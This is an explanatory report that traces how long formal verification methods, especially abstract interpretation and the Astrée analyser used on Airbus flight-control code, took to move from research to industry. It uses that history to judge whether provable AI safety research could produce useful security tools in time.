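# How long formal methods took to reach industry, and what that implies for provable AI safety research

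## What are formal methods, and why does it matter how long they took to be used?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, analysing and proving the behaviour of computer programs and circuits. They aim to let engineers calculate how software will behave before it is used, just as engineers calculate how a bridge will carry its load before anyone drives over it. The calculations for a bridge use differential equations, but those for software use formal logic because computers manipulate symbols. The computer scientist John Rushby explains in *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream* that this is where the word "formal" comes from.

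Industry now relies on these techniques in places, but adoption took a long time. Airbus uses them on flight-control software, and Microsoft uses them on Windows device drivers. Tony Hoare published one of the field's founding papers in 1969. When he left industry for a university in 1968, he expected that such research would not be widely used in industry until after he reached retirement age. Proof still played only a small direct role in large-scale programming when he wrote *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (Hoare, 1996), although he credited formal methods with supplying the concepts behind good practice. He retired in 1999, and in *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009) he judged that his expectation had come true.

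The length of that wait now matters to AI safety. Some researchers want mathematical guarantees about advanced AI systems. They may never get them, but some argue that the work would still be useful, for example in making software secure. Whether it would be useful soon enough depends on how long such methods take to be adopted.

### One line of code

Binary search is the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list: look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the target, and repeat. Each round needs the position halfway between the lowest and the highest position still in play. Programmers usually compute it like this, dropping any remainder:

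`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Testing the line means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Positions 0 and 10 give 5, positions 3 and 4 give 3, and positions 7 and 7 give 7, all of which are correct. But an ordinary whole number in the programming language Java can be as large as 2,147,483,647, so there are about 2.3 billion billion possible pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs every second would need about 73 years to try them all. A tester also cannot infer from the pairs tried how the rest will behave, as an engineer might when testing a steel beam, because a program's behaviour can change abruptly from one input to the next.

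Specifying the line means stating precisely what it must do or must never do. A first specification might be that whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result must satisfy low ≤ mid ≤ high. This is correct but rather weak, because a line that always returned `low` would also meet it. The search would still find its entry, but only by checking the list one position at a time. To rule out such a slow search, the specification has to require more, for instance that twice `mid` equals low + high or is exactly one less.

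To prove the line is to show by logic, without running it, that it meets the specification for every permitted input. The proof of the weak version is short. Since `low` ≤ `high`, the sum `low + high` is at least twice `low` and at most twice `high`, so half the sum lies between the two. Dropping a fraction cannot push the result below `low`, because `low` is a whole number. This argument covers all 2.3 billion billion pairs.

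It is also wrong about real computers. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that the binary search in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had proved and tested, contained the faulty line above for two decades before anyone noticed. Joshua Bloch had put the same fault into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke someone's program. With `low` at 1.5 billion and `high` at 2 billion, the sum exceeds the largest number the machine can hold in that format and wraps around to a negative number. Half of that is −397,483,648, which is not a position in any list. The fault shows only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which were unthinkable in the 1980s.

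The proof's logic was sound, but it assumed that machine integers behave like mathematical integers, which is false. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` fixes the line, and the fix can be proved correct within the machine's limit, because neither `high - low` nor the final sum ever exceeds `high`, so every intermediate result fits. Bloch concluded that programmers must both prove and test. Hoare came to a similar view, calling it his basic mistake to have set proof in opposition to testing.

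### What the tools deliver, and what they assume

Few people prove programs by hand any more. Most verification now uses four kinds of tool, which differ a good deal in what they give the user.

A type checker is the most familiar example, because most programmers run one every day as part of a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can execute). It labels each value with a kind, such as whole number or true/false, and rejects code that mixes kinds in forbidden ways. Rushby counts this as a simple formal analysis. Its power is limited because programmers expect it to be fast and to raise no false alarms. It would accept the faulty midpoint line, because every value in that line is a whole number. Its guarantees also depend on the language's rules being coherent and the compiler applying them properly.

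A static analyser goes further by examining the text of a program, without running it, and searching all possible executions for errors of certain built-in kinds, such as division by zero or reading past the end of a list. But it can be imprecise and give false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot occur in any real execution. Rushby gives the example of a program that divides by z + 2, where z = 3x + 6y − 1 and x and y are whole numbers. The divisor is always one more than a multiple of three, so it is never zero. An analyser with no rules for whole numbers cannot establish this (with fractions allowed, x = −1/3 and y = 0 would make the divisor zero), so it issues a false alarm.

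Designers of analysers therefore have to trade missed errors against false alarms. Coverity, a commercial analyser, keeps false alarms low and accepts that it will miss some errors; it still found an average of 0.434 bugs per thousand lines in 17.5 million lines of open-source code. The SPARK Examiner, a tool for programs in the language Ada, is sound, meaning that it never misses an error of the kind it checks for, but its users put up with more false alarms. Rushby reports that it found errors in avionics code that had already passed through the testing for the highest level of certification by the US aviation regulator. Only a sound analysis can show that a program is free of a given kind of error, and only if the analyser's model of the language and the machine is accurate.

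A model checker takes a description of a system as a set of states and the moves between them. For example, a microwave oven might be required never to be on while its door is open. The tool finds every state the oven can reach and either shows that none of them breaks the requirement or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in the forbidden state. This result applies to the real oven only if the description matches it. The number of states can also make checking difficult, since sixty on/off switches have more than a billion billion combinations. A bounded version of the method examines only runs up to a fixed length, say twenty steps, so it can miss violations in longer runs.

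Machine-checked proof can offer the strongest guarantees. A person, or increasingly a program, writes a proof that the code meets a full specification, and a separate checker verifies each step. The checker can be very small; *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions one of about 300 lines. Finding the proof takes the most effort, and in Rushby's account the skill and time involved confined such work to research and a few regulated kinds of product. Some languages are designed to reduce that effort. In Dafny, programmers write annotations that describe what each piece of code should do, and the tool generates a proof that the code matches them, assuming the annotations are right. Hoare likewise says that verification in general cannot protect against errors in the specification itself.

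### The fallback argument

Provable AI safety is research that seeks mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems, or of the systems around them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account. It calls for a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification relative to the model. The midpoint line had small versions of all three, and the part that failed was its world model, which described how integers behave. An AI that runs an electricity grid needs a world model of the grid. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of work, which it calls "guaranteed safety by design", among its recommended research areas.

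Suppose one doubts that any of this will ever work for general AI, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. There is still a case for doing the research, and it runs on three premises:

1. Provable AI safety may never cover general AI.
2. The attempt will still yield useful tools.
3. Those tools will come in time to matter.

In this report, fallback payoffs are useful results that fall short of a full-scale solution. Most of the argument for them appears in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote Dalrymple and Skalse's paper. Ammann maintains that the approach would be valuable even without full-scale solutions, mainly by securing critical infrastructure.

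Few people would dispute that general AI may stay out of reach of formal methods, and the claim has some theoretical support. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, argues that only narrow AI can be automatically certified to stay safe, because no general procedure can determine whether a system that keeps modifying itself will still be safe after its next change. This depends heavily on the preprint's definition of narrow, which covers any system that has stopped evolving in a certain technical sense, so a very capable AI that nobody allows to change might qualify. The practical doubts matter more. Ammann grants that the approach suits domains with solid science behind them, such as supply chains and power grids, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to write the specification. Tegmark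 and Omohundro are more ambitious. They think general AI built entirely from code that carries its own proof is feasible, and probably the only guaranteed way to keep control of it.

The claim about useful tools is better supported than most in this area. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that nobody knows how to formalise "don't harm humans", while it is quite easy to specify that no one gets into a computer without valid credentials. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already argued that verifiable low-level software and hardware could remove large classes of bugs from AI systems. Hoare's assertions are an earlier example of a useful tool. He proposed these statements inside a program of what must be true at a given point for proving programs correct. When he joined Microsoft Research after his retirement, he found developers instead running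 them in overnight tests to find where a program had gone wrong.

People disagree about whether such payoffs count as AI safety. In the comments under Ammann's post, one reader says that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Another replies that computer security and AI safety can't be separated, because a developer with a well-behaved and powerful AI could lose everything if a hostile state stole a copy. The second reader's argument seems stronger to me, at least for the computers on which AI companies keep their models.

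If AI able to do most research or most work arrives within a few years, as people with short timelines expect, a tool that needs twenty years to mature will come too late to help. Ammann concedes that being ready in time would require producing formal models and specifications substantially faster than the "historic base rate", and expects AI to provide much of the speedup. Tegmark and Omohundro consider whether automating the work will take decades, and reply that until recently most researchers thought GPT-4's abilities were decades away. This is a fair warning against confident pessimism, but it is not an estimate of how long the work will take. A commenter under Ammann's post calls most of the programme unhelpful for short timelines but would keep the part about software security.

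The third premise, that the tools will come in time, is thus a claim about dates, and the history of formal methods is the available evidence for it. General surveys of the field do not help much. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Verification and Formal Methods*, collected data on 54 industrial projects and found that the share using model checking rose from 14% in the 1990s to 59% in the following decade. But they chose projects already known to use formal methods, and they say the sample is highly biased. Such a sample cannot show how long an idea took to get from a journal into a product. Measuring that requires following individual techniques from year to year, as Redwine and Riddle did for software technologies in general.

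### Five dates

How long a formal method took to reach use depends on what counts as use, so this report distinguishes five dates. The idea date is the year the founding theory or algorithm was published. The tool date is the year a tool or proof first handled a system of industrial size. First use is when a shipped or operating product first relied on the result. The product date is the year a supported version became available to others. Routine use is when the method becomes normal practice for a class of products.

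A lag is the time between two of these dates, so it means little unless both are given. Which dates matter depends on the goal. Protecting the machines of a handful of AI companies would take only a first use or a few uses, while securing a country's power grids and water supplies takes something much closer to routine use.

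## How is the time from idea to practice measured?

*Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985), one of the most cited attempts to measure how long software ideas take to reach practice, put the average at 17 years. People still repeat the figure but disagree about which part of a technology's development it covers. Formal verification was one of the technologies studied, so how the study calculated the average matters when applying it to formal methods.

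### Seventeen years

Samuel Redwine worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, and William Riddle at a software company. At the time, the US Department of Defense was worried that new software techniques were reaching its projects too slowly. The two men gathered case studies, by experts in each field, of technologies from the 1960s and 1970s. The cases varied widely and included the Unix operating system, compiler construction, a US Air Force regulation on software, and formal verification.

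For each technology they listed the year in which it entered each of six phases, and the event that marked the entry. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes the phases and the events that separate them:

1. Basic research: people investigate ideas, until a key idea or a clear statement of the problem appears.
2. Concept formulation: researchers circulate ideas informally and solve parts of the problem, until someone presents a clear solution in a paper or a demonstration.
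3. Development and extension: people try the technology out and generalise it, until a usable version exists.
4. Internal enhancement and exploration: the developers apply it to real problems and write training materials, until people outside their group start using it.
5. External enhancement and exploration: this wider group does the same kind of work, until there is substantial evidence that the technology is valuable.
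6. Popularisation: vendors market supported versions of production quality and the user community grows. Redwine and Riddle marked two points in this phase, when the technology had reached 40% and 70% of the community.

The results are best known through Pfleeger's *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (1998). The quickest technology took 11 years, the slowest took 23, and the mean was 17. Pfleeger counts these years from concept formulation, the second phase, to the point where popularisation could be considered. They therefore exclude the basic research of the first phase and the time a technology took to spread from its first customers to 40% or 70% of the community.

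Pfleeger also reports that a technology took 7.5 years on average to become widely available once someone had developed it. These years are probably part of the 17, because Locklear describes them as running from a developed technology to popularisation, which would cover phases four and five. On that reading, formulating and developing the idea took about nine and a half years, and the rest was spent trying out something that already worked. Phase four alone, in which the developers use their own tool on real problems, took at least three years.

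According to Locklear, formal verification was in phase five in 1985, so people outside the original groups were using it but it had not become popular. By then it was 16 years old, counting from Hoare's 1969 paper. Locklear gives the 1985 position of fourteen technologies, and only six had reached popularisation: compiler construction, structured programming, Unix, the programming language Smalltalk-80, the Air Force regulation and software engineering principles. The lag to popularisation can only be calculated for technologies that reached it, so unless Redwine and Riddle estimated end dates for the other eight, including formal verification, the well-known average rests on about six cases.

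Redwine and Riddle were more careful than many who cite them. According to Locklear, they said that they had too few case studies to know what was typical, and that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. The same caution applies to predicting the timeline of provable AI safety from the history of formal methods. Still, anyone who forecasts a much shorter wait than past ones ought to have a reason.

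### What later authors did with the study

Fowler and Levine (1993), in *A Conceptual Framework for Software Technology Transition*, called maturation "normally a 20-year process", citing Redwine's work from 1984. A footnote limited this to radical innovations. They also objected that the phases lumped different kinds of work together. In their view, a technology passes through three life cycles, each run by different people: research and development, product creation, and adoption inside the organisations that use it. They moved early popularisation from the first cycle to the second, because making something that thousands of engineers can buy takes skills (pricing, documentation, customer support) that research groups usually lack.

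Pfleeger mainly criticized Redwine and Riddle for defining "technology" so loosely that it covered processes, standards and products. The breadth of a case affects its lag. Redwine and Riddle had noticed that a single concept, such as structured programming, matured quickly among specialists but spread more slowly beyond them. A broad area such as formal verification took a long time, partly because several of its components had to mature first. This is a good reason to date individual techniques rather than "formal methods" as a whole.

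She was also uneasy about measuring spread across all software developers, because many technologies suit only some of them. She preferred to count adoption within the audience that could benefit, though she admitted that this audience is often hard to identify. The choice matters a great deal for formal methods, because a technique used by every maker of flight-control software would still have reached only a tiny fraction of the world's programmers.

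The most thorough reuse of the six phases is *The Golden Age of Software Architecture* (Shaw and Clements, 2006). Software architecture is the study of how large software systems are structured. Shaw and Clements date its basic research from 1985, its concept formulation from 1992 and its popularisation from 2000, and they conclude that the field completed the course "pretty much right on schedule". That conclusion depends on the starting point. Popularisation came 15 years after the start of basic research, which fits the range of 15 to 20 years that they take from Redwine and Riddle, but only 8 years after the start of concept formulation, where Pfleeger begins counting. Those 8 years are shorter than any case in Redwine and Riddle's 1985 study.

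The count could arguably start much earlier. Shaw and Clements leave foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s out of their dates, but they credit David Parnas with observing in 1974 that a software system has many structures that serve different engineering purposes, an idea that later became central to the field. Counting from 1974 gives a lag of 26 years. All three calculations use the same field and end date, yet the longest lag is more than three times the shortest.

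The same uncertainty affects the original figures. Pfleeger's paper counts the 11, 17 and 23 years from concept formulation, Locklear counts them from basic research, and Pfleeger's slides *Making change* (1998) count them from the "idea". These starting points may be years apart.

Locklear also collected the articles that cite the 1985 study and recorded whether each affirmed or opposed it. Several critics offered their own models, such as the less linear life cycle that Raghavan and Chand proposed in 1989. Other articles applied the six phases to new fields, including robotic systems, where the progression took about 20 years. But citations mainly measure a study's reputation. They do not test whether 17 years was right for the technologies in the original sample, let alone for others.

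### The five dates, more exactly

Each of the five dates needs a rule that two people could apply and get the same year.

The idea date is the date of the first publication with enough detail for a reader to start building on the idea. Lectures and private drafts do not count, because later researchers can rarely date them.

In the tool date, industrial size means a size at which companies build that kind of product. A few thousand lines of code could be realistic for the core of a small operating system, but not for an air-traffic control system.

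First use requires that a product's makers relied on a result, meaning they would have changed the product or held it back if the result had been bad. If researchers analyse a program that is already on sale and the company takes no notice, their analysis gives a tool date at most.

A version counts as supported, which sets the product date, once someone has committed to maintaining it and helping users outside the organisation that developed it. Research code that anyone can download but nobody maintains does not count.

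Routine use is harder to date because no single event marks its start. It begins when most teams that make a named class of products would be expected to use the method. Redwine and Riddle's 40% mark is a possible threshold, but data on the share of users is rare, so a range of years is often more honest than a single year. The claim always has to name the class of products, because a method can be routine for processors and unknown in web development.

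These dates need not come in order. Fowler and Levine describe technology that researchers develop for a single application, such as a new avionics system. Engineers build the prototype straight into the product, with no vendor involved. Such a technique would have a date of first use but perhaps never a product date. With a programming language, the supported version may come out before anyone builds a product with it.

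Five dates give ten possible lags. Redwine and Riddle's 17 years start somewhat before the idea date, because concept formulation begins before anyone has published a clear solution, and end at roughly the product date. The closest comparison for a formal method is therefore the lag from idea date to product date. If the method was first used before the product date, comparing its lag from idea to first use with the 17 years would make it look quick.

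### Cases that do not fit neatly

The standard method of proving programs correct with assertions is named after Robert Floyd, who published in 1967, and Hoare, who published in 1969. *Program Verification*, an article from the University of Texas at Austin, traces the method to reports by Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann from the late 1940s. Dating the idea from those reports instead of from 1969 would add more than twenty years to every lag measured from it. A sensible rule is to use the publication from which the builders of later tools took the method, and to mention older roots separately. For Floyd and Hoare this gives a range of two years, which hardly affects a lag of several decades. The rule does tend to shorten lags, because almost any idea has earlier roots that it leaves out.

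Sometimes industry adopts only a weaker version of an idea. Hoare's assertions were meant for proving programs correct, but Microsoft's developers ran them as checks in tests. Counting those tests as the first use of program proof would be misleading, because nobody had proved anything, but so would saying that Hoare's idea had failed to reach industry. It is better to record two cases with the same idea date, one for assertions as checks and one for assertions as proofs, each with its own first use. The same applies to model checkers that only examine runs of limited length and static analysers that accept some missed errors. The weaker version usually arrives earlier, which is encouraging for anyone hoping that research will be useful even if it falls short of its full goal, but only if the weaker version does the job. A tool that finds many, but not all, of the flaws in the software guarding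 an AI company's computers is less useful against an attacker who needs only one.

*Secret use.* A company that uses a new method on its products has little reason to announce it, and may have reasons not to, for example if the method found an embarrassing fault. Even when people do publish, Shaw and Clements note, publication dates trail the work by varying amounts. The lag should be measured to the year of first use if a reliable account gives it. Otherwise the earliest report sets an upper limit. If an idea dates from 1990 and the first report of its use from 2005, the lag to first use is at most 15 years. If a use is kept completely secret, a technique that is in use can look as though nobody ever adopted it.

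Pfleeger's slides list the UK Ministry of Defence's use of formal methods among examples of accelerated adoption. The ministry insisted on formal methods for safety-critical systems when, she writes, there was little evidence about their benefits and no consensus on what counted as a formal method. A supplier might have met such a rule by writing a specification in mathematical notation without proving anything about it. The date of routine use should therefore depend on what development teams do, and the date of a rule is only indirect evidence of that.

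### Why finished cases look too quick

Even with perfect definitions, averaging the known lags gives a misleadingly short figure. If a technique has not yet reached the later date, we know only that its lag exceeds some number of years, so people tend to leave it out of the average. Slow techniques are more likely than quick ones to still be unfinished when someone counts, so leaving out the unfinished cases removes mainly slow ones.

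Suppose a historian in 2026 looks at five hypothetical techniques to find the typical lag from idea date to first use.

| Technique | Idea date | First use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1970 | 1980 | 10 |
| B | 1975 | 1989 | 14 |
| C | 1985 | 2003 | 18 |
| D | 1991 | none yet | more than 35 |
| E | 2004 | none yet | more than 22 |

The three finished cases have a mean lag of 14 years. But D and E have both waited longer than any of the finished cases took. There are several ways to take them into account:

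| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the finished cases only | 14 years |
| Middle case of all five | 18 years |
| Mean of all five, as if D and E reached first use in 2026 | 19.8 years |
| Total years waited, divided by the number of first uses | 33 years |

The median lag is C's, since two techniques were quicker and two have already taken longer, and this will stay true whatever happens to D and E. The third calculation gives a minimum of 19.8 years for the mean, because D and E, if they are ever used, will have longer lags than the ones assumed here.

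The last calculation estimates the mean itself. The five techniques' waits total 10 + 14 + 18 + 35 + 22 = 99 years, with three first uses, or one for every 33 years of waiting. If a technique had the same chance of reaching first use every year, about 3%, the average wait would be about 33 years. That assumption is unrealistic, because a technique has almost no chance in the year after publication and a much better one once a good tool exists. Even if the assumption held, three first uses are so few that the true average could be little more than ten years or well over a hundred. The 33-year estimate is therefore unreliable, but it shows how far the unfinished cases can move an estimate that started at 14 years.

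Some techniques will never be used. Pfleeger mentions companies that gave their developers software-engineering tools which later disappeared from the market. If D is never used, it has no lag, and the mean lag for all five techniques does not exist. The share of techniques that reached first use within a given time is a more robust measure. Here it is one in five within ten years and three in five within twenty, whether D and E are used late or never. These figures are also closer to what somebody with short timelines needs to know.

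The same bias can falsely suggest that adoption is speeding up. An idea from 2016 that had reached first use by 2026 took at most ten years, while one from 1976 could have taken fifty. If a historian compares only ideas that reached first use, recent ones will look faster than old ones even if nothing about adoption has changed. A fair comparison would measure what share of all ideas from each period, adopted or not, reached first use within, say, ten years.

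The choice of cases adds to the problem, as it did in the survey by Woodcock and colleagues. Abstract interpretation, model checking and type inference are famous partly because industry adopted them, so the average time they took to reach industry would probably understate the wait for a typical new technique.

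## How long did abstract interpretation take to reach aircraft software?

Abstract interpretation analyses a program by calculating with approximate descriptions of its values, such as "between 0 and 100", instead of the values themselves. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory in 1976 and 1977. Airbus began using Astrée, a tool built on the theory, on the flight-control software of its A380 airliner at the end of 2004, 27 or 28 years later. The team that built Astrée had started only three years before Airbus began using it. The figure of 27 or 28 years is open to dispute, because a company called PolySpace was selling an analyser built on the same theory by 1999.

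### One loop

The following program counts from 0 to 100:

```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 1
```

A reader can easily see that `x` never exceeds 100, but an analyser has to reach that conclusion by a mechanical procedure that also works on programs of a hundred thousand lines. The simplest such procedure keeps an interval for each variable, giving the lowest and highest values it might have. The most important interval for `x` is the one at the top of the loop, just before the test `x < 100`, because every iteration passes through that point.

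| Stage of the analysis | Range of `x` at the top of the loop |
|---|---|
| First arrival | 0 to 0 |
| After one round | 0 to 1 |
| After two rounds | 0 to 2 |
| Widening | 0 to 2,147,483,647 |
| Narrowing | 0 to 100 |

Adding one round at a time would give the right answer after a hundred rounds. But the main loop of a flight-control program runs until someone switches the computer off, and many loops have a limit that depends on an input. The Cousots solved this with widening. If a bound is still moving after a few rounds, the analyser sets it to the largest number the machine can hold.

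The analyser then checks the widened range. If `x` is anywhere from 0 to 2,147,483,647, the test lets only the values 0 to 99 into the loop, and adding one gives 1 to 100. Together with the starting value 0, that makes 0 to 100, which lies inside the assumed range. A round that starts in the assumed range therefore ends in it, so by induction `x` never leaves it. The analyser then adopts the tighter range of 0 to 100, a step called narrowing. Another pass gives the same range, so the analyser stops. The program leaves the loop only when `x` is at least 100, so `x` must then be exactly 100. In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Patrick Cousot (2024) works through a similar loop and describes widening as a way of capturing mathematical induction.

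The method is sound because of a condition on each kind of statement. Write γ(E) for the set of actual values that a description E stands for, so that γ of "0 to 99" is the hundred whole numbers from 0 to 99. For every statement S, the designers supply an approximate counterpart S♯ that satisfies

S(γ(E)) ⊆ γ(S♯(E)).

In words, running the real statement on any value that E allows never gives a value outside the approximate result. The result of widening must contain both of the ranges it combines, and repeated widening must eventually stop. Once the designers have proved these facts for widening and for each kind of statement, the analysis is sound for every program, without a separate proof for each one.

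Narrowing does not always recover the exact answer. Suppose a second variable counts down while `x` counts up:

```
x = 0
y = 100
while x < 100:
    x = x + 1
    y = y - 1
```

Here `y` falls from 100 to 0. Its lower bound keeps falling during the analysis, so widening sets it to −2,147,483,648. Narrowing cannot raise it again, because the loop tests only `x`, and separate intervals for `x` and `y` don't record how the two are related. The analyser therefore falsely warns that `y - 1` may fall below the smallest number the machine can hold.

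Intervals cannot express the fact that `x + y` equals 100 at the start of every round, so removing the false alarm takes a richer kind of description. An abstract domain is a family of descriptions together with its rules for each kind of statement. Intervals are one abstract domain, and most of the later work on Astrée went into finding others. No domain can remove the false alarms from all programs, because no mechanical method can always decide whether a program will go wrong.

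### From a summer school to PolySpace

At a summer school in 1973, Radhia Cousot watched the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing invariants, which are statements that remain true each time the program goes round a loop. Afterwards she had the idea of calculating the invariants instead, starting with intervals. The couple worked in isolation at first, and reviewers later showed them earlier papers on program analysis. None of those papers used widening, so their methods could not handle intervals.

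Patrick and Radhia Cousot first described abstract interpretation in a 126-page report in French, which hardly anyone has cited. Their 1976 conference paper, in English, contained widening, the interval example and the claim of soundness. The 1977 paper, usually cited as the founding one, added narrowing and a general framework. The idea date is 1976 because a reader could have started building from that year's paper. Counting from 1977 would make every lag a year shorter.

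Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs soon developed a domain that could express any linear inequality among a program's variables, and Halbwachs implemented it in an analyser. The analyser worked surprisingly well on small programs such as a sorting routine. But the computation this domain requires grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a flight-control program has thousands. The Cousots then spent nearly a decade mainly on the theory of program proof before returning to static analysis around 1990.

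On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its first flight. Miné (2012), in *Introduction*, traces the failure to a line of code that converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, the program did not handle the resulting error, and the computer shut down. Engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, where the number had always fit. The failure cost more than 370 million dollars, according to an estimate Miné cites in a later *Introduction* (2014).

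Monniaux and Miné (2019), in *Verification of Control System Software*, report that researchers at INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, were then commissioned to design an analyser that could detect such errors. Their analyser, IABC, became the commercial product PolySpace. Its main developer, Alain Deutsch, had belonged to the Cousots' group, according to École Normale Supérieure's *Former members of the “Abstract Interpretation” group*. Cousot dates the product's launch to January 1999 and calls it the first industrial application of abstract interpretation.

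Cousot wrote that 25 years after the event and got at least one date wrong, putting the A380's first flight in January 2005 instead of April. But a May 1999 summary of one of his lectures, *Abstract Interpretation and Static Analysis*, supports the launch date, because it already described static analysis as being industrialised. PolySpace thus reached the market less than three years after the rocket failed, and 22 or 23 years after the Cousots' first papers.

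### Airbus's problem

Airbus was among PolySpace's early users and found that it raised too many false alarms. On 28 January 1999, at a Paris seminar that Radhia Cousot had helped bring about, the Airbus engineer Famantanantsoa Randimbivololona asked her for more detailed discussions. These led to Daedalus, a European project that ran from 1999 to 2003 and brought together Airbus, academic groups, PolySpace and AbsInt, a small German company that made analysis tools. One aim was to improve PolySpace, but according to Cousot, the company was reluctant to adopt the group's proposals.

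By 2001 Airbus was planning the very large aircraft that became the A380. Its size required more control by software, and the company worried about the cost of testing that software. *Vérification de l’absence d’erreurs à l’exécution dans des logiciels industriels critiques* (Cousot, 2007) puts the main flight-control program at 130,000 lines for the first version of the A340 and a million for the A380.

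Laurent Mauborgne (2014), in *ASTRÉE*, explains why the existing tools did not suit Airbus. The company had no formal specifications to check its programs against. Tools that search for likely bugs were of little use because the strict rules for writing critical software left very few bugs to find. Theorem provers could not handle floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use for fractions, and required highly trained experts, whom Airbus could not hire. Sound analysers ran automatically but produced more false alarms than Airbus's engineers could investigate.

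This last objection mattered a great deal. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) estimates that if an analyser cannot clear 5% of the operations it checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines, settling the rest by hand would take several years of work, and people would have to look again whenever the program changed.

Patrick Cousot argued that specialising an analyser for one class of programs could make it both more precise and faster. He proposed a small prototype to show that the ideas PolySpace had passed over were worthwhile. Eight researchers voted unanimously, by secret ballot, to build it. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* dates the start of development to November 2001.

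The team took most of its specification from the rules of the programming language C, so Airbus did not have to write one. Under those rules, a program must never divide by zero, read past the end of an array, or do anything else that the language leaves undefined. The team added a rule that whole numbers must not wrap around, so its analyser would have warned about the faulty midpoint line in binary search. Meeting this specification does not establish that an aircraft responds correctly to the pilot, but it does rule out a class of failures that includes the one on Ariane 5.

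### Removing 1,200 false alarms

The team began with a 10,000-line subset of avionics code. Most of it was generated by a program that translates engineers' diagrams into C, so it was unusually regular, with one big loop and no pointers (variables that hold the location of other data). By June 2002, after about seven months, the analyser had proved that this subset had no runtime errors.

The next program was the A340's main flight-control software, with 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables. The analyser that had handled the subset raised 1,200 alarms on it. The program had already run for ten years without a runtime error, so the researchers could assume that practically every alarm was false. They would trace an alarm back through the code to find where the analysis had lost information, then change the analyser. Sometimes they only had to make an existing rule more precise,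 but when the proof depended on a fact that none of the domains could express, they had to invent a new domain. One cause of imprecision often produced dozens or hundreds of alarms, so a single improvement could remove them all.

Antoine Miné's octagon domain handles the kind of fact that intervals miss in the countdown loop. It can express any constraint of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are variables and c is a number. The relation x + y = 100 is two such constraints, x + y ≤ 100 and −x − y ≤ −100. With both, narrowing brings `y` back to the range 0 to 100.

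*The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, gives an example closer to aviation, a rate limiter. Each round, it reads an input between −128 and 128 and moves its output toward that input by at most 16. The output also stays between −128 and 128, but intervals cannot establish any limit for it. Octagons gave a range of −261 to 261, which is wider than necessary but narrow enough to rule out an overflow.

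The computation an octagon requires grows with the cube of the number of variables, so a single octagon covering all 10,000 would be far too slow. The team instead had the analyser form small groups of variables that appeared together in the code. For the A340 program it made 2,600 octagons, averaging four variables each, but only 400 improved the result. Rerunning the analysis with just those 400 cut the time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

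Digital filters needed something new. These are short pieces of code that smooth a signal, such as a sensor reading, by mixing each new reading with earlier outputs, and control software is full of them. Suppose a filter computes

new output = 1.5 × last output − 0.7 × the output before it + input,

with an input between −1 and 1. If all we know is that both earlier outputs lie between −M and M, the new one might be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1, or 2.2M + 1. This is greater than M whatever M is, so no interval ever passes its check, and the analyser warns of an overflow. In reality the output stays small. It could exceed M only if the last output were close to its maximum while the one before was close to its minimum, and the filter never produces that combination.

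Plotted against each other, the last two outputs of such a filter stay inside an ellipse. For a filter with coefficients a and b, where 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, and with an input no larger than t in size, Blanchet and colleagues show that a round of the loop preserves

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k, provided that k ≥ (t / (1 − √b))².

Here X is the last output and Y the one before it. In the example a is 1.5, b is 0.7 and t is 1, so k = 37.5 is large enough. The ellipse then confines the output to between −14 and 14. This calculation ignores rounding errors, which the actual domain takes into account. The researchers found the general form of this invariant by inspecting parts of the program where the analyser could give no bounds. Cousot and colleagues doubted that an automatic procedure could have found it, because the procedure would have had to discover the idea of an ellipse from a list of failed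 intervals. Airbus's engineers could not have solved the problem by supplying the correct bounds themselves, because the interval domain could not have used bounds that fail the same check.

Trace partitioning removed another group of alarms. Suppose a program sets d to 1 if a condition holds and to −1 otherwise, and then computes 1/d. Merging the two cases gives d the range −1 to 1, which contains zero, so an interval analysis warns of a division by zero. If the analyser keeps the cases apart until after the division, d is 1 in one case and −1 in the other, so it gives no warning. Keeping cases apart doubles the work at each test, so the team did it only in a few selected functions.

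Counters also caused alarms. If a program adds one to a counter whenever a certain event occurs, an analyser that sets no limit on running time will report that the counter may eventually overflow. But the program checks for the event at most once per clock tick, and flight time is limited. In one of Cousot's examples the limit is 3.6 million ticks, so the counter cannot exceed 3,600,001.

Engineers have to supply that limit and the ranges of the sensor inputs, and the proof holds only if these values are right. An analyser given Ariane 4's ranges could well have found no error in the code that destroyed Ariane 5.

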